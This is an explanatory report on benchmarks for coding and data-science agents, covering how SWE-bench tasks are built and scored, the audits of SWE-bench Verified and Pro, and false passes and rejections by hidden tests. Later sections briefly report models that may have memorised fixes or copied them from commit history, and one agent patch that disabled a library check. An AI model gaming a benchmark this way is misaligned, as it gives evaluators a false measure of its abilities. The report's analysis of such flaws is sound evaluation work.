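# Benchmarks for Software Engineering and Data Science Agents: How They Work and What They Miss

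## What a benchmark for coding and data-science agents is made of

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a fixed way of scoring them, so that people can compare AI systems on the same work. Benchmarks for coding and data-science agents take their tasks from software engineering and data science. Software engineering is building and maintaining programs, which includes fixing bugs, adding features and writing tests. Data science is handling and analyzing data to support decisions, and its tasks range from cleaning a table or answering a question from a spreadsheet to training a model that predicts next month's sales. These fields became the usual testing ground for AI agents largely because a computer can run the results and check them.

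### The working parts

Each task consists of an instruction, a starting environment and a grader. The instruction is ordinary prose, such as a bug report or a question about a data file. The environment is usually a container, a sealed package of code, data and libraries that starts in the same state every time. The grader turns the agent's output into a verdict or a number, and can be a set of automated tests, an answer key, a metric, a marking scheme or a person.

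Benchmarks differ in how much detail their instructions include. *Choosing Coding-Agent Benchmarks for Practice* (Shayanfar, Gallaba and Hassan, 2026) studies five benchmarks, three of which are labelled "feature implementation". FEA-Bench supplies the names and signatures of the functions the agent should write. FeatBench describes the wanted behaviour and leaves the agent to work out which code to change. FeatureBench removes at least 100 lines from a working program, usually leaving the empty function shells in place, and asks the agent to restore the lost functionality.

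These benchmarks test agents, which are language models that run commands and read the results in a loop until they submit an answer. *Agentic Software Issue Resolution with Large Language Models* (Jiang, Lo and Liu, 2025) distinguishes agents, in which the model chooses each step based on what it has just seen, from pipelines, in which human designers fix the sequence of steps beforehand and the model only fills in each one.

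A model by itself only produces text. The harness is the software that turns that text into actions, gives the model its tools, prompts and limits, and controls how much of the earlier work stays in its context. Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex are harnesses. Many authors call this software a "scaffold" and use "evaluation harness" for the separate system that prepares tasks, launches agents and checks outcomes. The choice of harness matters a good deal, because a benchmark score measures a model in a particular harness. *Position* (2026), a paper on the mismatch between coding benchmarks and current agents, describes the effect of changing the scaffolding, environment or context as comparable to the gap between successive model generations.

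### One attempt, from instruction to verdict

Suppose a Python calendar library omits February 29 in leap years, and a user describes the fault in an issue, a written report on the project's public page.

The attempt begins when the evaluation harness starts a container with the base commit, the version of the code before the fix. The harness gives the model the text of the issue and a list of the tools it may use. The model replies with a command, perhaps a search for the word "February". The harness runs the command in the container and returns the output, and the model sends another command. After several turns, the model has opened the right file, changed two lines, and written a short script that reproduced the fault before the change and now runs without error. It then submits its work. The attempt would also have ended if the model had reached the time limit before submitting.

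The agent produces a patch, a record of the lines it added and removed. The grader then runs hidden tests, automated checks the agent never saw. In SWE-bench, the best-known benchmark of this kind, some of these tests failed on the old code and passed after a human developer fixed it. Others check that existing functions still work. The human fix, called the gold patch, is the reference solution, but the agent's patch need not resemble it, because different changes can pass the same tests.

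The grader checks the state of the code and ignores the agent's own account of its success. Anthropic gives the example of an agent that books flights. The transcript may end with a confirmation, but the outcome is whether the reservation exists in the database. Researchers still keep the transcript, also called a trajectory, because it shows how the agent reached its result.

If every required test passes, the benchmark marks the task "resolved". Shayanfar and colleagues use the word to mean that the benchmark accepted the run, not that the project's maintainers would take the patch or that the tests cover everything that matters. A grader can accept a wrong or incomplete solution (a false pass) or reject a correct one (a false rejection).

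Benchmarks then combine the verdicts into a score, usually the pass rate, which is the share of attempts that the grader accepts. Some report pass@k, the share of tasks that an agent solves at least once in k attempts, which cannot fall as k grows. Agents behave differently from run to run, so careful evaluators repeat the runs and average the scores.

### Four ways of marking

Hidden tests suit tasks that produce running code. Other tasks produce a number, a set of predictions, or writing or code whose quality is partly a matter of judgement. *Construct Validity of Coding Benchmarks for LLM-based Agentic Coding Tools* (Berndt, Ralph and colleagues, 2026) describes how nine current software benchmarks grade their tasks, and *Measuring Data Science Automation* (Testini, Hernández-Orallo and Pacchiardi, 2025) does the same for data science. The grading methods they describe fall into four families.

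| Grader | Examples | What a pass means |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden tests | SWE-bench Pro (1,865 tasks from 41 repositories); SWE-bench Multilingual (300 issues, nine languages); DeepSWE (113 tasks that people wrote from scratch) | The requested behaviour works and, where the suite checks for it, older behaviour still works, as far as the tests reach |
| Answer matching | InfiAgent-DABench (257 questions about data files); DA-Code (500 analysis tasks) | The result equals a stored reference: every sub-question in InfiAgent-DABench, every element that the instruction specifies in DA-Code |
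| Competition metric | MLE-bench (75 contests from the Kaggle website); MLAgentBench (13 machine-learning tasks) | There is no natural pass. The agent's result earns a number, which MLE-bench compares with a human leaderboard; MLAgentBench looks for improvement on the task's own metric |
| Rubric or human review | FrontierCode (150 tasks by repository maintainers); SWE-Atlas (284 tasks by experts) | The work meets a list of criteria: all the mandatory ones in SWE-Atlas; in FrontierCode one failure on a blocking criterion brings the rubric score to zero |

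A rubric is a list of criteria that people, or more often another language model, judge one at a time. Some benchmarks use more than one grading method. FrontierCode and SWE-Atlas both run programmatic checks alongside the rubric, and DA-Code switches to a metric with partial credit when the task is to build a predictive model. Vibe Code Bench asks for whole web applications and uses a browser agent to test them on 964 typical user journeys. A journey passes when at least 90% of its steps succeed, so it can pass even if a step fails.

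Purely human grading is rare. Testini and colleagues describe a 2023 evaluation in which six professionals judged GPT-4's data analyses, using a human analyst's work as the baseline. They note that human grading gives a fuller view of the work but costs more and is less reproducible.

The choice of grader also determines how freely an agent may work. MLE-bench scores only the predictions, so an agent can produce them by a method no person would use. StatLLM, a set of 207 statistics tasks, instead compares the text of the generated program with a human-written one, so a correct program that looks different can lose marks. Testini and colleagues object to this kind of grading because it measures how closely a machine substitutes for a person doing the job the usual way, and makes little allowance for a system that would do it differently.

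### From single functions to work in a terminal

Early coding benchmarks did not let a model run commands and respond to the results. HumanEval, from 2021, has 164 hand-written Python problems, each asking for one function and each with 9.6 tests on average, according to *Software Development Life Cycle Perspective* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025), a survey of 178 benchmarks. The model wrote each function in a single reply, with no existing program to read and no chance to try again after the tests ran. MBPP, from the same year, has about 974 easier problems. Both became standard, and HumanEval still appears in more of the survey's papers than any other benchmark. Because HumanEval had few tests per problem, a successor, HumanEval+, expanded them roughly 80 times to catch errors on unusual inputs.

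Satish Chandra, a software engineer at Google, writes in *Benchmarks for AI in Software Engineering* (BLOG@CACM) that HumanEval is saturated, partly because models improved and perhaps partly because of contamination, the exposure of a model to a benchmark's tasks or solutions. He adds that HumanEval's puzzles don't resemble people's daily work, though they may resemble what people do to prepare for job interviews.

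SWE-bench, which followed in 2023, tests models on real software. Its 2,294 tasks come from 12 Python projects, and each pairs a past issue with the change that resolved it. A model must find the relevant code among thousands of lines before editing anything. A single prompt and answer suit that work poorly, and Chandra credits SWE-bench with essentially starting the move to agents, which can search, run code and correct themselves. Jiang and colleagues counted 35 papers in 2024 and 122 in 2025 on agentic systems for resolving issues.

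Terminal-Bench broadened the range of tasks further. It gives the agent a command line in a container and a job to finish, which need not involve changing a software project; version 4.0 has 66 such tasks. *RigorBench* (2026) describes this sequence of benchmarks as a trajectory of increasing realism, and the tasks have also become longer. DeepSWE pairs shorter descriptions with larger code changes, and FrontierSWE's 34 tasks include scientific computing, performance optimisation and AI research. Most repository benchmarks still assume that the software already exists and needs completing or repairing, as *ICAE-Bench* (2026) points out. In Vibe Code Bench, one of the exceptions, the agent starts from a written specification.

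### Why this work, and who reads the scores

Programming and data analysis were convenient to test because code can be run and because there was a large stock of public material with answers attached. Wang and colleagues note that comparing the text of two programs cannot reliably show whether they do the same thing, whereas running them checks this directly on the cases tried. SWE-bench started from about 90,000 pull requests, the changes that programmers propose to a project. MLE-bench took its contests and their scoring functions from Kaggle, and DS-1000 drew its 1,000 data-science problems from the question site Stack Overflow. Chandra adds that machine-learning researchers want large test sets that can be scored automatically and give a steady signal to optimize.

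Public projects are convenient sources, but models also train on public material, and setting up each project so that its tests run is slow. According to Jiang and colleagues, this setup is the most labour-intensive step in building a benchmark.

Model developers are the most visible users of benchmark scores. Berndt and colleagues found nine coding benchmarks in the reports for GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon, the newest frontier models at the time of their October 2026 study. Only DeepSWE and Terminal-Bench appear in all three reports. When OpenAI launched GPT-6.2 Astra and the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol on 17 November 2026, it said that Sol came within 0.5 percentage points of Astra on FrontierCode 2.0 at about a fifth of the cost per task, as IBTimes UK reported in *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026). OpenAI made the comparison itself, with both models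 at their maximum reasoning settings.

Buyers and product teams ask the narrower question of whether an agent will do their work. The study by Shayanfar and colleagues grew out of the need to pick a benchmark for feature implementation. They measured how widely each reference change spreads over a project's files, how much it adds relative to what it removes, and how central the affected code is to the rest of the program. Every pair among the five benchmarks differed on at least two of these three measures, so a team has good reason to compare a benchmark's tasks with its own past changes before relying on the score. Buyers also care about cost. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) put GPT-6.2 Sol level with the older GPT-6 Astra on a general index, at about 15% of the cost per task. Chandra, who builds such products, sees a benchmark as a pre-launch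 stand-in for real users' reactions that is quicker to get and less trouble for the users.

Safety assessments also use benchmark results. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has a section on the evaluations behind the "High" level of AI self-improvement. The Russian-language outlet InfoCity, in *OpenAI представила флагманские модели GPT-6.2 Astra и Sol* (2026), explains the category as the ability to speed up the development of new AI, and reports that GPT-6.2 Astra is the company's first public model at that level. Much of AI development consists of programming and experiments on data, so tests of those skills are relevant to this rating.

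### Work that has few benchmarks or none

Few benchmarks cover the parts of software work where answers are hard to check. Wang and colleagues sorted their 178 benchmarks by the phases of a software project. About 61% test implementation, mainly writing code, while 5% test requirements engineering (working out and recording what the software should do) and 3% test design. They found no public benchmark for managing requirements as they change, for software architecture (how a system divides into components) or for database design. None of the nine requirements benchmarks they list tests an agent. They attribute the shortage of design benchmarks to the difficulty of turning open-ended, creative reasoning into a standard, objective test.

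These figures count benchmarks, not how often people use them, and the survey files each benchmark under one main phase even when it covers more than one. Some newer benchmarks also cover more kinds of work. SWE-Atlas has 124 questions about how a codebase works, 90 test-writing tasks and 70 refactoring tasks, in which the agent reorganises code without changing what it does. The imbalance probably remains, though. Berndt and colleagues, looking at the 2026 benchmarks, conclude that success at implementation does not necessarily show that an agent can understand requirements, design architectures, review code or maintain existing systems. Chandra's list of neglected work includes code review and debugging, for which researchers have proposed benchmarks that never became widely used.

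Testini and colleagues checked 34 data-science evaluations, 15 of assistants and 19 of agents, against a list of 16 activities. The evaluations concentrate on understanding a dataset, preparing it and building a model towards a given target. Fewer cover data management or exploratory work, such as deciding which business question the data could answer. None covers acquiring data or devising a product from the results. Testini and colleagues give two reasons for these gaps: exploratory work has no fixed right answer to score against, and activities such as understanding a client or collecting data require complicated interaction with the outside world.

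A benchmark can also cover less than it appears to, because a task may require an activity that the grader never checks. InsightBench gives an agent a table of synthetic business records and a loose goal, such as analysing the trends in incidents. The agent has to explore, prepare and model the data, but its score depends only on how many of the planted findings it reports. Only three of the 19 agent evaluations (BiasBenchmark, Tapilot-Crossing and IDA-Bench) include a user the agent can talk to, and in all three another language model plays the user.

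## How past GitHub fixes become test-graded tasks

Each SWE-bench task is based on a fix that somebody has already made. GitHub, a website where programmers store and discuss open-source code, keeps a record of the reported problem, the code at the time, the fix and, often, the new tests that came with it. In *SWE-bench*, Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023) developed a procedure for turning these records into tasks in bulk, and most later benchmarks of this kind adapt it.

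### From pull request to task

Jimenez and colleagues downloaded all 93,139 pull requests from 12 popular Python projects, including the web framework Django, the plotting library Matplotlib and the documentation generator Sphinx. They kept a pull request only if the project had merged it, its text or commit messages linked it to an issue (with a phrase such as "fixes #24"), and it changed at least one test file, which suggests that the contributor wrote a test for the fix. That left 11,407 candidates.

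A script then splits each candidate's changes into two patches. Changes to files with a word like "test" in their path become the test patch, which the agent never sees, and the rest become the gold patch. The instruction consists of the issue's title and text, plus any comments posted before the contributor's first commit. Later comments are excluded because they might give away the solution. The agent starts from the base commit.

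The last step is to check each task by running its tests. Jimenez and colleagues worked out by hand which version of Python and which libraries each release of each project needed. For each task, they installed the old code, added the new tests and ran them, then applied the gold patch and ran them again. They kept a task only if at least one test failed before the patch and passed after it. They also discarded tasks whose first run produced import or attribute errors, since these often mean that a test calls a function or class that the fix introduced, and nobody could guess its name from the issue.

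About one in five candidates qualified, leaving 2,294 tasks. Django supplies 850 of them, while Flask, a small web library, supplies only 11. The median gold patch edits about 15 lines in a single function, in a codebase of nearly 400,000 lines.

### The scoring rule

Test results from before and after the gold patch determine which tests are used for grading. Fail-to-pass tests failed before the patch and passed after it, so they check the fix. Pass-to-pass tests passed both times, so they check that older behaviour still works. The grader ignores all other tests.

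Call the two sets F and P. For an agent's patch p, let r(t, p) be 1 if test t passes once the patch is in place, and 0 if the test fails or does not run. Then

$$\text{resolved}(p)=\prod_{t\,\in\,F\cup P} r(t,p)$$

The product is 1 only if every test in both sets passes. The benchmark score is the average over all N tasks:

$$\text{score}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\text{resolved}(p_i)$$

A patch that is too badly formatted to apply, even after an automatic attempt to repair it, scores 0.

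The median task has one fail-to-pass test and 51 pass-to-pass tests. A patch that fixes the bug but breaks one of the 51 gets the same score as an empty patch. Jimenez and colleagues classify such near misses, calling this kind "Breaking Resolved," but the headline score gives them no credit. This made little difference to the scores of 2023 models, because most of their failed patches did not make even one fail-to-pass test pass.

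The check that older behaviour still works is also limited, because the grader runs only the test files that the original contributor changed. A patch could break something those files don't test and still count as resolved.

### One task from start to finish

The task sphinx-8713 takes its number from the Sphinx pull request that fixed a fault in Napoleon, a Sphinx extension. A user had reported that Napoleon formatted a section headed "Other Parameters" wrongly when a particular setting was on, and had included the suspected lines of code and an example that reproduced the fault. The original download contained 4,931 Sphinx pull requests. Of these, 645 met the three conditions, and 187, including this fix, were left after the test runs.

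The contributor's fix makes the responsible function check the setting and, if it is on, format the section the way Napoleon already formatted ordinary parameters. Jimenez and colleagues describe an attempt by SWE-Llama, a model they had trained on about 10,000 issues and fixes from other projects. It had no tools and had to write a patch in one reply, from a prompt containing the issue and the full text of the files that needed editing.

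SWE-Llama edited the right function, but made it behave as if the setting were always on. This resolved the user's complaint but broke the output for everyone who had the setting off. One test generates documentation with the setting off and compares it with the expected text. The two didn't match, so SWE-Llama failed the task.

Here the test caught a real mistake in a case the issue did not spell out. A test that goes beyond the issue can also be unfair, and this was the main problem SWE-bench Verified was meant to remove.

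### What reviewers removed to make SWE-bench Verified

In one SWE-bench task, a user of the machine-learning library scikit-learn points out that a function ignores its "copy" argument and asks whether they have missed something. The maintainers decided to phase the argument out, so the hidden test requires a deprecation warning in the exact words they settled on while discussing the pull request. The agent cannot read that discussion. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) uses the case to argue that the original benchmark underestimated what models could do.

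OpenAI worked with 93 software developers, who reviewed 1,699 tasks picked at random from the 2,294. Three developers independently judged whether each task's issue made clear what was wanted and whether its fail-to-pass tests would reject valid solutions. They graded the severity of each problem from 0 to 3. OpenAI discarded a task if any of the three gave a grade of 2 or 3, or if it had any other serious flaw. OpenAI chose this strict rule knowing that it would also remove usable tasks.

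The filter removed 68.3% of the tasks the developers reviewed, leaving roughly 540. The developers flagged the tests in 61.1% of tasks and the description in 38.3%, and many tasks had both problems. From the remaining tasks, OpenAI kept as many as possible that would take a developer more than an hour, then drew the rest at random to reach 500. A typical remaining task comes from the algebra library SymPy. The issue gives an expression that makes a function crash, and the hidden test checks that same expression.

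The filtered set is easier overall. The developers estimated that 45 of its 500 tasks (9%) would take more than an hour, compared with about 22% of all the tasks they reviewed, and that 196 would take less than 15 minutes. GPT-4o scored 16% on the full benchmark and 33.2% on Verified, both in the best open-source harness OpenAI tried.

To check whether the score rose because the tasks were fairer or because they were shorter, OpenAI compared tasks of similar estimated length. Scores still went up, most clearly among the shorter tasks, where it had the most data, so removing impossible tasks probably explains a good part of the gain. The evidence is fairly thin because OpenAI ran each harness only once, and the time estimates came from developers who did not necessarily know the projects.

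### Other languages, images and newer issues

Verified kept SWE-bench's other limits. Every task was in Python, few involved images, and the list of issues was fixed. Later benchmarks mostly keep the two test sets and change one of these features.

*Multi-SWE-bench* (2025) has 1,632 tasks in Java, TypeScript, JavaScript, Go, Rust, C and C++. Its construction follows the SWE-bench steps and ends with a manual check. SWE-bench Multilingual is smaller but adds PHP and Ruby. Its 300 tasks come from 42 repositories and run on the standard SWE-bench infrastructure, according to *Intern-S2-Preview* (2026), a report on a scientific AI model tested on the benchmark. *SWE-rebench V2* (2026) notes that most such collections are still too small for anything but evaluation, partly because they are expensive to build.

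Only about 2% of the original SWE-bench tasks include an image in the issue, but 32% of the Matplotlib tasks do, since a badly drawn chart is easier to show than to describe. *SWE-bench Multimodal* (2024) collects 619 tasks with visual elements from 17 JavaScript projects, including tools for web interfaces, maps and data visualization. The best system at release resolved 12.2% of them.

A model may have read the fixes for older tasks during training. *SWE-bench Goes Live!* (2025) addresses this with SWE-bench-Live, which keeps adding recent issues. An agent called RepoLaunch does the slow work of setting up each project. According to Jiang and colleagues, it reads the project's documentation, tries the installation commands and works through the errors until the tests run. Automation makes it practical to keep adding tasks, but it also removes the human reviewers who rejected two-thirds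 of the SWE-bench tasks, so unfair tests can end up in the benchmark unless the pipeline screens for them in some other way.

*SWE-rebench* (2025) also gathers fresh tasks, and its team runs every model itself in the same harness, with the same simple loop, prompts and standard context limit. The harness does not use the built-in tool-calling features that some models offer. This makes comparisons between models cleaner, though a model may do better in a harness designed for it. Once developers train a new model on this month's public code, this month's issues are no longer fresh for that model.

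### SWE-Bench Pro: longer changes and restricted code

Deng, Da and colleagues (2025) at Scale AI, a company that supplies data for training and testing AI systems, designed *SWE-Bench Pro* to be closer to professional work. They note that 161 of the 500 Verified tasks need a change of only one or two lines. Pro leaves out trivial edits, and its average reference solution changes 107.4 lines in 4.1 files, compared with 32.8 lines in 1.7 files for the original SWE-bench. No project supplies more than 100 tasks, so skill with one codebase counts for less than in a benchmark where over a third of the tasks come from Django. The tasks are in Python, Go, JavaScript and TypeScript.

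Pro also changes where the code comes from, and divides the tasks into three sets:

| Set | Tasks | Source | What Scale AI publishes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public | 731 | 11 open-source repositories | Tasks and scores |
| Held-out | 858 | 12 other open-source repositories | Nothing yet; kept to check later for overfitting to the public set |
| Commercial | 276 | 18 private codebases bought from startups | Scores only |

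The open-source repositories carry copyleft licences such as the GPL, which require people who distribute modified versions to share them on the same terms. Deng and colleagues expect the legal risk to keep such code out of the training data of commercial models, but this is a guess about how companies behave. OpenAI later found signs that models had seen some Pro tasks, though far fewer than for Verified. The commercial set is better protected because its code was never public. Claude Opus 4.1 had the best score on it in the original paper, at 17.8%.

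The instructions changed most. Verified deleted unclear tasks, whereas Pro rewrote the instructions and dropped tests that were irrelevant or too broad. For each task, people wrote a problem statement and a list of requirements based on what the tests check. Where the tests call new functions or classes by name, the instructions give the names. One task asks the agent to add Google Books as a backup source of data for Open Library, an online book catalogue. Its requirements include logging a warning and skipping the record when Google Books returns more than one match for a book.

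These additions raise scores substantially. GPT-5, at its high reasoning setting, resolved 25.9% of the public tasks with the full instructions and 8.4% with the problem statement alone. Claude Opus 4.1 fell from 22.7% to 8.2%. Deng and colleagues attribute the drop to false rejections, because an agent without the requirements may write a valid solution that fails the tests. But the requirements also save the agent from deciding what the feature should do, which is part of a programmer's job. Deng and colleagues accept that Pro measures how well a model carries out a well-described change, but not how well it resolves ambiguity.

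### Scores since 2023

The first scores came from language models without agents. Jimenez and colleagues used a keyword search to pick files from the project, put them in the prompt and asked for a patch. Claude 2 did best, with a score of 1.96%, and fewer than half of its patches could be applied to the code. Its score rose to 4.8% when the prompt contained exactly the files that the gold patch edits. Agents then quickly improved the results. The SWE-bench website describes SWE-agent, from the same group, as the first agent for software engineering, with a score of 12.47%.

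Much of the early progress came from better harnesses. OpenAI found that GPT-4's scores on SWE-bench Lite, an easier set of 300 tasks, ranged from 2.7% in an early search-based harness to 28.3% in a later one called CodeR. By the time OpenAI published *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* in 2026, progress on Verified had slowed to six points in six months.

| Date | Benchmark | Model and harness | Score | Source |
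|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | SWE-bench | Claude 2, keyword search, no agent | 1.96% | Jimenez and colleagues |
| 2024 | SWE-bench | SWE-agent | 12.47% | SWE-bench |
| August 2024 | Verified | GPT-4o in Agentless | 33.2% | OpenAI |
| August 2025 | Verified | Best score at the time | 74.9% | OpenAI |
| February 2026 | Verified | Best score at the time | 80.9% | OpenAI |
| 2025 | Pro, public set | GPT-5 (medium) in SWE-agent, $2 cost limit | 23.3% | Deng and colleagues |
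| 2025 | Pro, public set | Claude Sonnet 4.5 in SWE-agent | 43.6% | Deng and colleagues |
| Mid-2026 | Pro, public set | Agents built on Claude Fable 5 | 80.3% | Jiang and colleagues |

The jump between the SWE-agent and GPT-4o rows is partly due to a change of benchmark, since the same GPT-4o setup scored 16% on the full SWE-bench.

The number of tasks behind a Verified score can vary too. The research institute Epoch AI uses 484 of the 500 because the others do not run reliably on its machines, according to its page *SWE-bench Verified*. OpenAI used 477 for GPT-5. Epoch AI estimates that leaving out its 16 tasks makes almost no difference to scores. However, its February 2026 overhaul of the harness, environments and token limits raised them significantly.

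Scores on Pro appear to have risen faster. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports a rise from 23.3% to 80.3% on the public set in eight months. The starting figure matches GPT-5 at its medium setting with a limit of 50 turns and $2. Deng and colleagues' main results mention the turn limit but no cost limit. In those results, GPT-5 at the high setting reached 41.8%, compared with 25.9% under both limits. Measured from their best result, Claude Sonnet 4.5's 43.6%, the gain is about 37 points instead of 57. That is still fast, but part of the published rise comes from the budget.

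The harness can also change which model ranks first. The Center for AI Safety's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* compares models in Terminus-2, a harness that offers only a command line. GPT-5.4 at its highest reasoning setting scored 50.5% there, 54.7% in OpenAI's Codex and 57.7% in OpenAI's published results. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 56.7% in Terminus-2, about six points ahead of GPT-5.4, but the 53.4% Anthropic had reported is about four points behind OpenAI's published score.

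Claude Fable 5's 80.3% on Pro reflects the state of the benchmark in mid-2026, before GPT-6.2 Astra and the other November models were released. In February, OpenAI had stopped reporting Verified scores, citing faulty tests and memorised solutions, and recommended Pro instead. It withdrew that recommendation in July after estimating that about 30% of Pro's tasks were broken. Artificial Analysis had already dropped Pro from its rankings, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*.

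## When hidden tests give the wrong verdict

OpenAI gave up on Verified and then on Pro partly because reviewers had found hidden tests that fail correct work. Tests that accept wrong work are also common, and they inflate scores. Both errors arise because a contributor wrote the tests to confirm one particular fix, in a project where people could discuss anything unclear, but the benchmark uses them to judge every fix an agent might write.

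### Where the errors come from

Most false rejections happen because the tests check a detail that the instruction leaves open. In one Verified task, a Django date-picking component crashes when a request contains an enormous year. The hidden test requires the repaired function to return exactly the string "0-0-0", which appears nowhere in the issue. Aggarwal and Hu (2026) explain in *Spec-Test Coverage Gap* that a developer could just as sensibly stop the crash by returning the values the user submitted, as the component already does for other invalid dates, but that fix would fail the test.

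The evaluation software can also reject correct fixes. Le, Shi and Xing (2026), in *On the Reliability of LLM-Based Vulnerability Patching Benchmarks*, describe an agent that correctly fixed a fault in Fiber, a web framework for the Go language, and rewrote an existing test to cover the fix. When the evaluation software tried to add the maintainers' tests to the same file, the two sets of edits conflicted and the task counted as a failure. Conflicts like this affected about 32% of cases in one full run. Le and colleagues now restore the affected test files before grading.

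False passes happen when tests cover too few cases. *UTBoost* (Yu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from the plotting library Seaborn, where a curve-fitting function had to handle missing data. The hidden test covered only data with gaps in both x and y. One agent's patch removed the gaps from x and y separately and raised an error if the two columns then differed in length. It passed the test but fails when only one column has a gap.

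False passes are easier to prove than false rejections. A single input on which an accepted patch misbehaves shows that the tests were too weak. But someone has to judge a rejected patch against an informal description of the task to tell whether it was correct, so most of what researchers know about false rejections comes from expert review.

### The audit of SWE-bench Verified

OpenAI's February 2026 audit covered 138 Verified tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each task independently, and another team checked every problem they flagged. The reviewers judged 59.4% of the tasks materially flawed.

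In 35.5% of the tasks, the tests enforced a detail of one particular implementation. In the task pylint-4551, a user wanted Pyreverse, a tool that draws diagrams of a program's classes, to read Python's type hints so that the diagram would show an argument's type. The developers' fix happened to add a function called get_annotation, and the test file imports that function by name. A solution that works but has no function of that name fails with an import error.

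In another 18.8%, the tests checked behaviour that the description left out. The pull request behind sympy-18199 fixed three issues with a function that finds roots in modular arithmetic, but the task description mentions only one, a missing root at zero. Models often added the missing root correctly and then failed the tests for the other two issues. The remaining 5.1% of tasks had problems that fit neither group.

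These shares correspond to about 49, 26 and 7 tasks, or 82 in total, 16.4% of the 500 tasks in Verified. If no model could pass any of the 82, the highest score would be 418 out of 500, or 83.6%. A model that scores 90% must therefore have passed at least 32 tasks that the reviewers judged flawed.

Such a score doesn't prove that the model cheated. OpenAI described the flawed tasks as "extremely difficult or impossible", but a model may solve one by guessing the name the maintainers chose, following the project's conventions, or remembering the fix, and the score alone doesn't show which of these it did. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had considered almost impossible, which prompted the company to test models for memorised solutions.

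The 59.4% does not apply to the whole benchmark, because OpenAI picked tasks that were hard for models. The 16.4% is closer to a minimum, since the audit left out the other 362 tasks. Aggarwal and Hu estimated how many of all 500 tasks have overly strict tests. They gave two language models, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, each task's issue and hidden tests, and asked whether every reasonable correct fix would pass. They flagged a task only when both models predicted that some correct fix would fail. On tasks with known answers, this method caught 89% of those whose tests human reviewers had found too strict and wrongly flagged 4% of those with sound tests.

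The two models flagged 117 Verified tasks, or 23%. They flagged 85% of the tasks that none of the top 30 agents on the public leaderboard had solved, but only 5% of the tasks that at least 90% of those agents had solved. The worst tests are therefore concentrated in the hard tasks, the ones that still distinguish between strong agents.

### The audit of SWE-Bench Pro

Pro was supposed to avoid these problems because its instructions include requirements that people wrote while consulting the tests. OpenAI's July 2026 audit found many flaws anyway. An automated filter checked the instructions, tests and past attempts for all 731 public tasks and flagged 286. OpenAI then reviewed those 286 in two ways. Investigator agents examined each task inside its repository several times, and a researcher made the final decision. Separately, five software engineers judged each task from the description,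 tests and gold patch before looking at the automated analysis.

The agent review found 200 broken tasks, or 27.4% of the 731, and the engineers found 249, or 34.1%. Neither review covered the 445 tasks that the filter had passed, so any flaws there went uncounted. The reviewers sorted the flaws into four kinds:

- overly strict tests, which enforce implementation details that the prompt does not specify
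- underspecified prompts, which omit requirements that the tests enforce and that an agent could not reasonably infer
- low-coverage tests, which check so little that an incomplete fix can pass
- misleading prompts, which point the agent towards the wrong behaviour or contradict the tests

OpenAI's overall estimate of about 30%, which led it to drop its recommendation of Pro, rests on these two counts.

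If broken tasks were impossible to pass, that finding would rule out the best score on the public set at the time, 80.3%. No score could exceed 72.6% if the 200 tasks that the agent review judged broken were impossible, or 65.9% if the engineers' 249 were. A model that scores 80.3% passes about 587 tasks and fails 144, so even if all its failures were on broken tasks, it would have passed at least 56 of the agents' 200 or at least 105 of the engineers' 249.

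Low-coverage tests explain part of this, because they make a task easier to pass. The agent review put about 30 tasks (4.1% of the benchmark) in that group, and low coverage was the engineers' most common label for each of about 69 tasks (9.4%). But even if the model passed every low-coverage task, it must also have passed at least 26 other broken tasks by the agents' count, or 36 by the engineers'. The estimate is rough, since the engineers often gave a task several labels.

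In those other tasks, the model met a requirement that the prompt had left out or contradicted. Guessing plausibly explains many of these passes. In Aggarwal and Hu's work, the top 30 agents solved 31% of the flagged Verified tasks on average, compared with 88% of the rest, so strict tests lower the pass rate without making success impossible. In a few tasks, the tests demanded an exact error message or a fixed order for a list, and nearly every top agent made the expected choice. Agents may often make the same choices as the maintainers because they have learned from similar code. Some models may instead have remembered the fix or found it in the project's commit history. The Decoder reports that Artificial Analysis dropped Pro because of such copying.

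### Patches that pass but are wrong

Aleithan, Xue and colleagues (2024) published the first count of false passes on SWE-bench in *SWE-Bench+*. They compared 251 patches from SWE-agent with GPT-4, all of which had passed every test, against the gold patches. They judged 78 (31%) to be incorrect, incomplete or made in the wrong part of the code. For another 82, the issue or its comments already contained the solution. A patch copied from the issue can be correct, so those 82 show that some tasks were too easy, not that the tests gave the wrong verdict.

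Excluding both groups cut the agent's score from 12.47% to 3.97%. The paper also reports 5.49%, apparently because that calculation keeps 35 more patches that the leaderboard counted as resolved but whose logs did not show a full pass.

Aleithan and colleagues judged the patches mainly by reading them, which is error-prone. For example, they counted one patch as incorrect that should behave the same way as the gold patch. It lets a program loop backwards through a Django collection by reversing the keys of the underlying dictionary, while the gold patch reverses the dictionary itself. In Python, both give the keys in reverse order.

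Later studies ran the code instead. In UTBoost, Yu and colleagues had GPT-4o write extra tests and ran them on both the gold patch and the accepted patches. Two of the researchers then reviewed every difference in the results. They found inadequate tests in 26 Verified tasks, where 92 of 584 accepted patches (15.7%) were wrong. They also found that when a test's log entry ran over two lines, SWE-bench's log parser could record a stray comment as the test's name and lose track of the test. Fixing the parser and adding the new tests turned 169 agent passes on Verified into failures.

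Wang, Pradel and Liu (2025), in *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?*, studied the accepted patches of three agents on Verified. They first ran all the developers' test files, including those that SWE-bench leaves out, and 7.8% of the accepted patches failed. They then used a language model to write tests looking for differences in behavior between the agent's patch and the gold patch, and found a difference for 29.6% of the accepted patches.

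Wang, Pradel and Liu inspected 77 of the differing patches by hand, since a difference is not necessarily an error, and found 28.6% certainly wrong. One of these was meant to fix a SymPy bug in which creating a point with ordinary coordinates raised an error about imaginary numbers when automatic evaluation was off. The agent disabled the check for imaginary numbers in that mode, so the library would accept points it should reject. Extrapolating from the sample, they estimated that about 11% of accepted patches were wrong and that false passes had raised the agents' scores by about six percentage points.

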